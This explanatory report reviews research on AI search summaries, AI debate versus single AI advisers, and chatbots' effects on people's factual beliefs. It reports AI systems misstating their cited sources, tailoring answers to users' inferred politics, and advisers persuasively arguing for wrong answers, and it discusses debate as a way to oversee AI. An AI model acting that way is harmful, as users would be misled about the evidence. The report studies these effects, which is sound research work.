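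Readers can still learn from sources deliberately chosen to oppose each other by checking their arguments, and they can still average independent numerical estimates that disagree. They can do both without believing that the two sides have equal support.

The effect of false balance on accuracy also depends on what readers already believed. If an article leaves everyone 50% confident in a true claim that nearly all experts accept, readers who were fairly sure of it become less accurate, while those who doubted it because they had heard mostly from the dissenters become more accurate. Adding an accurate statement of where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies could help the doubters further and mislead the others less.

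## Which sources AI search shows and how it summarises them

A reader who opens two conflicting articles can at least see that they conflict. If she asks an AI system instead, it selects the pages and how much of each to use, and its answer may be a single paragraph that doesn't show the disagreement.

### How AI search produces an answer

Most AI search systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents that a search program has just found. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) built a simple version for an experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?*. Their program looked for passages close in meaning to the user's question, added them to the model's instructions along with the earlier conversation, and had GPT-4 answer from them. Commercial systems are more complicated, and their owners publish few details. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*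 (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the summaries above many Google results come from a version of the Gemini model that works alongside the ordinary ranking system.

Suppose someone asks AI search whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. Studies and regulators have given different impressions, and AI search can leave out that difference at any step of selecting and summarising sources.

| Step | What the system does | How the disagreement can disappear |
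|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into a search phrase | The phrase is "aspartame cancer risk", which favours pages that warn of one |
| Retrieval | Finds pages that match the phrase | Pages with the other answer use different words or block AI systems |
| Selection | Keeps the passages closest to the question | A study's alarming result stays in and the paragraph on its limits drops out |
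| Summary | Writes an answer from those passages | The answer follows one side or leaves out words such as "may" |
| Citation | Links the answer to pages | The links look varied, but most of the text comes from one of them |

A model that answers only from the passages it receives can't report a disagreement they don't contain. The user also can't tell from the links how the system produced its answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages an AI system apparently visited from those it cited.

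### The sources each system cites

The *Answer Bubbles* audit of March 2026 used 11,000 questions that people typed into Google, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The researchers put them to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search, Google's AI Overviews, and the AI search service Perplexity running Grok 4.1 Fast. They also collected ordinary Google results and GPT-4o-mini's answers without search. Newer models have replaced the models tested, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

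| | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one source | 97% | 58% | 75% | 99.8% |
| Average sources per question | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Encyclopedias and reference sites, share of citations | 27% | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| News, share of citations | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums, share of citations | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

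The average for AI Overviews includes questions for which Google showed no overview. When one appeared, it cited about seven pages.

GPT-4o-mini's and Google's lists of 100 most-cited sites have about 40 sites in common. The researchers report this as an overlap of about 25% because they divided the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one list. By the same measure, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results scored 68%, which is about 81 sites in common.

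On individual questions, the systems agree much less. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 11,500 queries in December 2025. For a typical query, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results each listed about nine pages and had roughly three in common. AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot had about two in common, although Google makes both.

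Ordinary search engines also differ from each other in the sources they show. In a smaller sample, Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary results from Google and Bing overlapped even less than Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews did. But someone who uses either search engine still sees a page of competing links, whereas someone who reads only an AI answer sees one selection of sources already combined into a summary.

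AI Overviews are also less stable than ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues made trivial changes to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. They measured the similarity between the old and new sources on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. The similarity was 0.49 for AI Overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results. When a query was repeated unchanged, it was 0.69 for AI Overviews and 0.86 for ordinary results. The text of the answer changed more when the sources changed more.

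Some sources are missing from AI answers because their publishers withhold them. Gemini never cited any of 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in both Google's results and AI Overviews, including the BBC, Reuters, *The New York Times* and *Nature*. All 21 had told Google not to use their pages for Gemini. Publishers may have good commercial reasons for this, but if only the careful newspapers block AI systems, chatbot users will get only the careless ones' reporting.

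So far there is little sign that AI Overviews rely on much worse sites than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that nearly 30% of the sites cited in AI Overviews were not on the first page of results for the same query. On average, though, the cited sites were more credible than those on the first page. Grossman and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction for questions about American politicians. In AI Overviews, 11.4% of the sources had questionable credibility ratings, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% for Gemini, though only about half of those sources had a rating.

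### What the summaries leave out

Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers when it didn't search, 1.5% when it did, and 1.0% of AI Overviews. *Answer Bubbles* interprets this as a loss of cautious language but not of confident language. That seems too strong, because words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, falling from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews. GPT-4o-mini's answers also grew from 87 words to 140 when it searched, so they contained about two tentative words on average either way. AI Overviews averaged less than one. Tentative words made up 2.2% of Perplexity's answers, close to GPT-4o-mini's rate without search.

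Less hedging can also be appropriate. Many of the questions were like "when was the first cell phone call made", and a system that has just looked up the date has less reason to hedge. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so the drop in hedging doesn't show that the answers were overconfident. The drop would matter more on a question like the one about aspartame, where "may" could be the most important word in the source.

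In the same audit, the researchers split answers to 1,100 questions per system into single statements and estimated how strongly each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 points lower than the average page cited for the same question, and pages with a negative tone scored 14 points lower. Wikipedia scored 5 points higher. A user who sees Reddit among the links may think the answer reflects people's own experiences when it mostly follows Wikipedia. The low score for negative pages could mean that AI Overviews tend to leave out warnings and criticism, although a page can disagree with the others without having a negative tone.

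Part of this pattern comes from the method. For each statement, a page's score came from its best-matching passage, so longer pages had more chances to match. Pages of under 200 words scored 13 to 18 points below average, but the gap almost vanished when the researchers averaged over all of a page's passages instead. They report that check only for length, and forum posts and Wikipedia articles may well differ in length too. A low score also isn't necessarily a fault, since the page might be wrong or repeat the others.

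Xu and colleagues checked for errors by breaking AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and comparing each with the pages cited for it. In the text the researchers could retrieve, the cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of claims and did not address another 7.0%. An average overview contained about 13 claims, so there was roughly one claim that conflicted with its sources for every two overviews. Overviews that cited better sites were not noticeably more faithful to them.

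An answer can pass this test and still hide a conflict. If three pages report that aspartame is safe and two report a risk, a summary of only the first three can be faithful to every page it cites while omitting the risk.

On openly disputed questions, AI Overviews often open by taking a side. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Of the AI Overviews, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of these may have set out both sides further down. When the evidence strongly favours one answer, a firm opening is reasonable and avoiding one would create false balance. But many debate questions depend partly on values, which retrieved pages cannot settle.

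### How often people open the cited pages

Users could recover some of what a summary loses by opening its sources, but they rarely do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

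The 1% figure may be slightly too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, and they collected the results pages in April, at least ten days after people had searched. The sources in AI Overviews change over time, so some people may have clicked a page that was no longer cited when the results were collected. Even if the true figure were several times higher, clicks on cited sources would be rare.

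This comparison can't show that overviews reduce clicks, because questions that trigger an overview may also be easier to answer without clicking. Agarwal and Sen ran a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, which can show whether overviews have that effect. A separate study, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), reports that they found a substantial fall in clicks to other sites when people saw AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues put the fall in clicks on ordinary results at 38% and found that users were no more satisfied.

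People who use a separate chatbot such as ChatGPT often visit other sites in the same sitting. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used records from an opt-in panel in the United States and Britain for February 2026. About 34% of chatbot sessions included no other web page, compared with 19.5% of the same users' ordinary search sessions. The rest of the chatbot sessions included outside pages, more often before the chatbot than after it. Some of those users may have been comparing sources, but the records don't show whether the pages and the conversation were about the same subject. Iannelli and Ai both work for the company Scrunch AI and did not disclose the size of the panel.

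### More topics and narrower questions

The largest experiment on AI search and news found that AI search broadened what readers came across. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 people who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in October and early November 2024. The newspaper randomly showed some of them an AI answer, citing up to five *Post* articles, above the usual search results. The rest saw only the usual results.

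Lee and colleagues sorted the paper's archive into 58 topics and called the 14 with the most readers "shared information". Readers with AI answers received 69% more shared information. Their reading was also spread more widely, rising from the equivalent of 4.6 equally read topics per person to 5.6. The ten most popular topics made up 37% of their reading instead of 41%.

Much of this increase comes from how the researchers counted. They gave every AI answer shown on screen the same weight as an opened article, whether or not anyone read it, and assigned it the topics of the articles it cited. When only opened articles are counted, 35% of readers with AI answers and 37% of the others reached a widely read topic, and the spread of topics per person did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with AI answers searched 29% more often, so they seem to have found the answers useful.

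The experiment also measured topics within one publisher's archive, but not viewpoints or accuracy. An answer that draws on five articles about immigration counts the same whether they agree or contradict one another. Lee and colleagues warn that AI summaries may obscure disagreement.

In a ticket-search experiment, by contrast, people with a chatbot explored less. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalogue of about 4,000, with a chance of winning tickets. The first group used menus and a search box, the second used a chatbot, and the third had both.

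| | Menus | Chatbot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49% | 63% | 53% |

The menus listed music, sports, and arts and theatre, while the chatbot offered an empty text box. People using the chatbot asked for what they already had in mind. One asked for "food related events", which the catalogue didn't contain. People looking for a particular event were not measurably worse off with the chatbot than with menus. Among people with nothing particular in mind, those using the chatbot valued their chosen event at about $16 less than similar people using menus.

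Allu and Kagan found no difference between GPT-4.1-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But all three received the same list of events from the same search program and differed only in how they worded the reply. A newer model might still help if it could plan its own searches or suggest categories the user hadn't considered.

Sharma and colleagues asked 115 Americans to research a political topic (universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt) using a conventional search engine, a chatbot with references or a chatbot without them. All three tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries that went against the person's existing view from the share that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 with the chatbots. People typed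 about three or four queries each, so chatbot users asked roughly one more one-sided question for every two people. Showing references made no difference.

The chatbot users' attitudes did not change more than the search users' did, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when all participants then read two new articles, they agreed more with the one that supported their view than with the one that opposed it, and this gap was larger among the chatbot users. It was 0.8 points on a five-point scale after conventional search and 1.8 to 1.9 points after using the chatbots. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made users' questions even more one-sided. Neither experiment tested what people knew.

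All three sets of results can be true at once because they concern different parts of a search. A reader might ask only why a new speed limit is a bad idea, never think to ask about air quality, and still get an answer that draws on five articles and covers more topics than the single article she would have opened. The set-ups also differed. *The Washington Post* added AI answers to its existing results, while the ticket chatbot replaced the menus. When Allu and Kagan offered both the chatbot and the menus, people searched almost as many categories as with menus alone and were just as happy with their choice.

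The balanced document collection probably protected Sharma and colleagues' participants from the effects of slanted questions, since it had about as many pages on each side. The searches about caffeine and nuclear energy showed that a slanted phrase can return slanted pages on the open web, and a wider range of topics does not prevent this.

### Choosing between pages that disagree

When a system retrieves sources on both sides of a question, the model has to decide how to use them in its answer. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models a disputed question with two passages from real web pages, one supporting yes and one supporting no, and recorded which answer the model chose. The models tested, which included GPT-4, Claude Instant and LLaMA-2, are now old.

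The models tended to favour the passage that matched the question more closely, though GPT-4 did not show this correlation. Adding an opening line to identify the text as being about the question made the models favour a passage substantially more often. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone either made no difference or made the models favour it less often.

Relevance is a reasonable thing to look for, since a page that addresses the question directly is often the most useful one. But a publisher can tailor a page to a question more easily than it can produce evidence. References are a weak guide unless someone checks them, so ignoring whether a page has them may not be much of a failing.

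Wan and colleagues told the models to answer only yes or no, which prevented them from reporting the disagreement. A short explanation would also have resolved some of the conflicts. For example, one page said that coral snakes live in Africa and another said they live in the southern United States, and a good answer would have explained that the pages described different groups of snakes. *ConflictScore* (2026) proposes a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence when they write short reports, a task closer to what AI search does.

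A single page can determine what an AI Overview says. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found an overview that named Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, reported that Paul had won. People were already searching for the result when no reliable source could have reported it, a gap known as a data void. Google seems to limit this risk by showing overviews less often for new topics. They appeared for 4.8% of queries that had started trending within the past five days and for 12.7% of older ones.

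Later work suggests that models do take the source of a claim into account. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download, using invented sources so that the reputation of real ones couldn't influence the result. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference.

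People make a similar error when they treat four articles that quote one expert almost like four separate experts. The error may be more serious in AI search, because a system can retrieve many copies of one story and the user never sees that they are copies. Schuster also developed a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources. The problem therefore looks at least partly fixable.

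### Answers that vary with the user's politics

Google showed Democrats and Republicans similar news sites in the browser studies of 2018 and 2020. A chatbot that remembers its users can adapt the answer itself to each user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this with ChatGPT running GPT-4o, another superseded model. They created three imaginary users, one with views typical of Republicans, one with views typical of Democrats and one with no stated views. They gave ChatGPT the first two users' positions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but not which party each user supported.

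The researchers either typed these positions into the settings, where users can describe themselves, or discussed them with ChatGPT until it saved them to its memory. They then opened new conversations and asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers to the Republican user mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while those to the Democratic user mentioned democracy and global matters more. Both methods had similar effects. The answers to the user without stated views most resembled those to the Democratic user whose positions were in the settings.

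The study used three imaginary users and eight questions, so it can't establish how common or how large such differences are. ChatGPT's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared them mostly by reading. They looked at emphasis and vocabulary, and did not test whether ChatGPT stated different facts or cited different sources. Different emphasis can still matter, as the word counts from Fox and CNN suggest, because two accurate answers can leave out different things. A chatbot may also agree with opinions its users state, but these questions were about subjects the users had not mentioned, so they would have had little reason to suspect that their politics affected the answers.

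## Two AI advocates compared with one AI adviser

An AI summary can hide a disagreement between its sources. One way to show it is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers and let the user decide. The AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to check systems that have more knowledge than they do. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Such debates have since usually done better than a single AI adviser in experiments. But in most of these experiments the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, much more often than a good chatbot is wrong.

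### How the two set-ups work

In both set-ups, a person called the judge first chooses between two possible answers and rates her confidence. In a debate, the experimenters then assign each of two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, a different answer to defend. The systems present their arguments and reply to each other over several rounds, and in some experiments the judge can question them. The judge then answers again.

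A single adviser argues for whichever answer the experimenters gave it. The judge can ask it questions, but no second system contradicts it, and she doesn't know whether its answer is right.

Suppose two AI debaters are arguing about whether a city's new speed limit cut accidents. The first reports that accidents fell by 12% the following year. The second replies that they fell by 11% in neighbouring towns that kept their old limits. The judge asks the first debater for better evidence, and it points out that deaths fell by a third. The second answers that they fell from six to four. A judge with a single adviser on the "yes" side would hear that accidents fell by 12% and deaths by a third, but would learn about the neighbouring towns only if she thought to ask and the adviser answered candidly.

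In a debate, one side always argues for the correct answer, while a judge with a randomly assigned adviser hears that argument only half the time. But a debate also gives the wrong answer equal time, which would be false balance in a newspaper.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged claims that researchers had already checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

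GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, played both the debaters and the adviser. It could cite web pages from a collection that included misinformation so that the wrong side also had sources to quote. Each set-up had 448 sessions, and each session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Debate: correct before and after | Single adviser: correct before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
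|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 5 points (not significant) |

The sceptics' accuracy rose in both set-ups, and the difference between the set-ups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The experiment also doesn't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics, because Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect on the two groups (p = 0.13).

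Debate improved the judges' average Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering "50%". The single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. However, some judges may have used 0 on the 0-to-100 confidence scale to mean a pure guess, which would make the scores look too bad in both set-ups.

The single adviser had a small overall effect because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out: 85 right answers became wrong and 79 wrong answers became right (counts calculated from the published percentages). Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two formats.

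The mainstream judges corrected about 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after talking to a single adviser. Debate's whole advantage in this group came from judges changing fewer of their right answers.

The comparison wasn't randomised. All 68 judges used the single adviser first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those 51 also had practice from using the single adviser. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the full group's had been, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

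### Questions about science and technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of using the same judges twice by showing each participant only one session. Each session covered one of ten subjects, such as quantum computers or images of black holes. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them before losing interest. Claude Opus 4.5 either argued both sides or acted as the adviser. People in the debate group read a finished debate, while those in the adviser group could question the adviser.

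| | Participants | Correct before | Correct after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than the adviser did, but it turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones. The same was true for the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment.

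The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Its final score was about 9 points higher than the adviser group's, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. A final accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have experts in each field check them.

The average confidence of people with a single adviser rose from 57% to 73%, but they did not become more accurate. In the debate group, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

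A third group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. This result gives little support to Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The p-value was 1.0 after correction for the number of tests, and the confidence interval of 49% to 67% includes chance.

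The highest accuracy came from combining several people's judgements. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. The most accurate method gave confident members more weight, and under it the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, so simple voting did about as well as expected. Discussing the debate with one another made people more confident but no more accurate.

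AI judges gained much less. After reading debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These models already answered most questions correctly, so a skilled advocate for the wrong side had more right answers to overturn than the other advocate had wrong answers to correct.

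### If the adviser were usually right

Outside these experiments, people don't normally use chatbots told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues called such an adviser a weak baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They also let the AI choose which answer to defend, with AI models as judges. Judges did slightly better with a single adviser than with a debate when the AI chose correctly, but they were less likely to follow it after a debate when it chose wrongly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which also uses AI judges, compares debate with an adviser that isn't forced to argue for falsehoods.

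We can use the COVID-19 experiment to estimate how often an adviser would have to be right for human judges to be as accurate with the adviser as with debate. The final column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| The adviser's answer | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge agreed | 135 | 135 | 121 |
| Right, and the judge disagreed | 83 | 0 | 62 |
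| Wrong, and the judge agreed | 90 | 0 | 17 |
| Wrong, and the judge disagreed | 140 | 140 | 69 |

With a right adviser, judges ended up correct in 183 of 218 sessions, or 83.9%. With a wrong one, they were correct in 86 of 230, or 37.4%. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, a judge's expected accuracy is therefore

37.4% + *p* × (83.9% − 37.4%)

This equals debate's 70.1% when *p* = 32.7 ÷ 46.5 = 0.70. Judges would therefore do at least as well with an adviser as with debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, judges would reach about 79%, nine points better than with debate. Someone who accepted everything that adviser said would be right 90% of the time.

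Rahman and colleagues did not make this calculation, which is a rough extrapolation from their data. If the sessions are treated as independent, sampling error alone puts the break-even point anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The break-even point is about 74% for the mainstream judges and 63% for the sceptics. Choosing thoughtful judges for the debates may also have made debate look more effective than it is. If debate had added the same 6.9 points to the single-adviser group's starting accuracy, accuracy after debate would have been 68.3%, and the break-even point would have fallen to 66%.

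The result of the calculation would change little if people trusted an adviser more because they knew it was usually right. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy judges reached with debate. Greater trust would help judges more when the adviser was right and hurt them more when it was wrong, and at 70% the two effects roughly cancel.

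The judges' ability to tell good advice from bad matters much more. In the COVID-19 experiment, correct advisers talked judges out of a wrong answer 75% of the time, while incorrect advisers talked them out of a right answer 51% of the time. If judges had followed correct and incorrect advisers equally often, the break-even point would have been about 87%.

They may well do so on other questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with GPT-4.5. On the last question in the first experiment, the adviser always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, but the difference is not significant. The students had little confidence on these questions. Across four experiments,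 the truth had an advantage only when people were already very sure of their own answers, as some of the COVID-19 judges probably were. Debates might also work less well where people can't recognise the better argument, which would bring the break-even point back down.

The experimenters in the COVID-19 study also assigned the adviser's mistakes at random, whereas a chatbot's own mistakes are probably more common on hard questions, where its users are least able to spot them. Debate may not help on those questions, because a system that doesn't know the right answer may argue for it badly.

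Even if the break-even point were exactly 70%, users would need to know whether their adviser was above it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed an adviser that had always been right far more often than one that had always been wrong (67% versus 21% of the time). Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people learned nothing useful about which adviser to trust. Many people ask chatbots about things they can't easily check, so they get little such feedback.

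### An adviser that was right three times in four

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the break-even point directly. The study gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An AI system answered three of the four correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question a chatbot for as long as they liked, and half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

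People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not, but neither group improved significantly more than the other. The extrapolation from the COVID-19 data also predicts a near tie for an adviser that is right 75% of the time, with people right 72% of the time with the adviser and 70% with debate. People who had not read the two arguments did significantly worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers.

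The two experiments had similar results for right and wrong advice. With both groups combined, participants were right about 82% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 37.5% of the time (72 of 192 cases) when it was wrong. The corresponding figures in the COVID-19 experiment were 84% and 37%. In 20 of the 72 cases, however, the chatbot had ended up supporting the right answer during the conversation, so its advice wasn't really wrong.

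In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. But it also made their Brier scores worse (0.376 compared with 0.329), probably because they moved less towards the AI's answer, which was usually right, and so were less confident in many correct answers. These scores probably use a version of the formula that doubles the result, so they aren't comparable with those from the COVID-19 experiment.

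On this evidence, someone who wants the best average result from an AI system that is right three times in four has little reason to hear both sides. People who mostly want protection from an AI system's mistakes might still prefer to.

### When the advocates know more than the judge

Debate has done best in experiments where the advocates could read something the judge could not. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard questions about a long text, but debate beat a single adviser in 2023 when Julian Michael and colleagues let the advocates read a text hidden from the judge. In a similar experiment in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human judges could reach 88% accuracy, according to Rahman and colleagues.

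When the judge can't see the text, an adviser for the wrong side can avoid the passage that would show that side is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' mistakes with single advisers in the 2023 experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent with the same text can point to the missing passage. Debate helps for much the same reason in Milgrom and Roberts' model, where opposed parties can hide evidence but not forge it.

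A user of AI search is in a similar position when she reads a summary without opening the pages behind it, although she could open them. A second system would help only if it had found the evidence that the first left out. If both systems were copies of one model working from the same one-sided search results, the second would add little that the first had missed.

However, the truthful side may still lose when the debaters know more than the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate about who was guilty in a detective story that the debaters knew and the judges didn't. Of the 72 judges who read the plain versions, 51% picked the right suspect, no better than chance. How a debater presented its case also shifted verdicts by about 9 points, whichever side was telling the truth.

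The test was difficult because the false suspect in each story was the innocent character whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty, and the judges could not question the debaters. In the plain debates, judges were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke second may have been harder. There was no single-adviser group, so the experiment can't show whether judges would have done better or worse with one adviser.

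The experiment also casts doubt on using confidence to decide whose judgement to trust. After reading Carro and colleagues' debates, people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for people overall. But the most confident judges of the detective stories were right less than half the time. Giving confident people more votes worked best on questions about science and technology, but it might have made the verdicts on these stories worse.

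## What conversations with chatbots do to factual beliefs

The single advisers in the AI debate experiments argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Everyday chatbots are right more often, and asking them factual questions seems to improve people's beliefs about as much as searching the web does. But a chatbot can convince people of false claims if someone instructs it to, and people are poor at noticing when it is wrong.

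### Asking a chatbot or searching the web

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements before and straight after the research. Their ratings on the two subjects they had not researched served as a second comparison.

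Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. Researching a subject raised the odds of a higher rating for true statements, relative to false ones, by about 30%, after allowing for changes on the other subjects. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. Both groups also moved towards progressive opinions on the subjects they researched, which isn't evidence for or against accuracy.

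The estimated difference between chatbots and search was close to zero, but the trial doesn't establish that they are equally good. To show equivalence, the margin of error would have to fit inside the range of differences that Luettgau and colleagues had decided to treat as negligible. They note that it instead extends beyond that range in both directions. The chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

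Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached a similar result in two experiments with nationally representative American samples, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. None of these trials tested whether the knowledge lasted, but in the fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues, users of an AI tool had lost most of their advantage after ten days.

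What users do in a conversation may matter as much as what the chatbot tells them. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot tutor built on Llama 3.1. They gave the tutor news articles on subjects such as unemployment and air quality, and instructed it to guide people through the evidence without giving them the answers. Participants took the same test of knowledge and confidence before and after each conversation.

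When more of the tutor's text consisted of explanation, people's confidence rose more. Their knowledge rose only to the extent that they used more words associated with reasoning and uncertainty, such as "because" or "perhaps". Longer conversations mainly helped reflective users who already felt able to understand politics. If this pattern is causal, a passive user could become more confident without knowing more, which would worsen her calibration. But the study had no comparison group, and people who were already learning more may have written more thoughtfully as a result.

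Feeling informed is weaker evidence of learning than a test of knowledge. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) gave 331 Germans a chatbot to help them compare parties before the 2024 European election. Users found it informative, especially those with less education, but the study had no comparison group and relied on users' own reports, which can differ from what they learned. The French and German news followers in the experiment by Altay and colleagues, for example, learned a little without feeling any better informed.

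### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on correction by chatbot. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds with evidence. A control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, according to Neuroscience News. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

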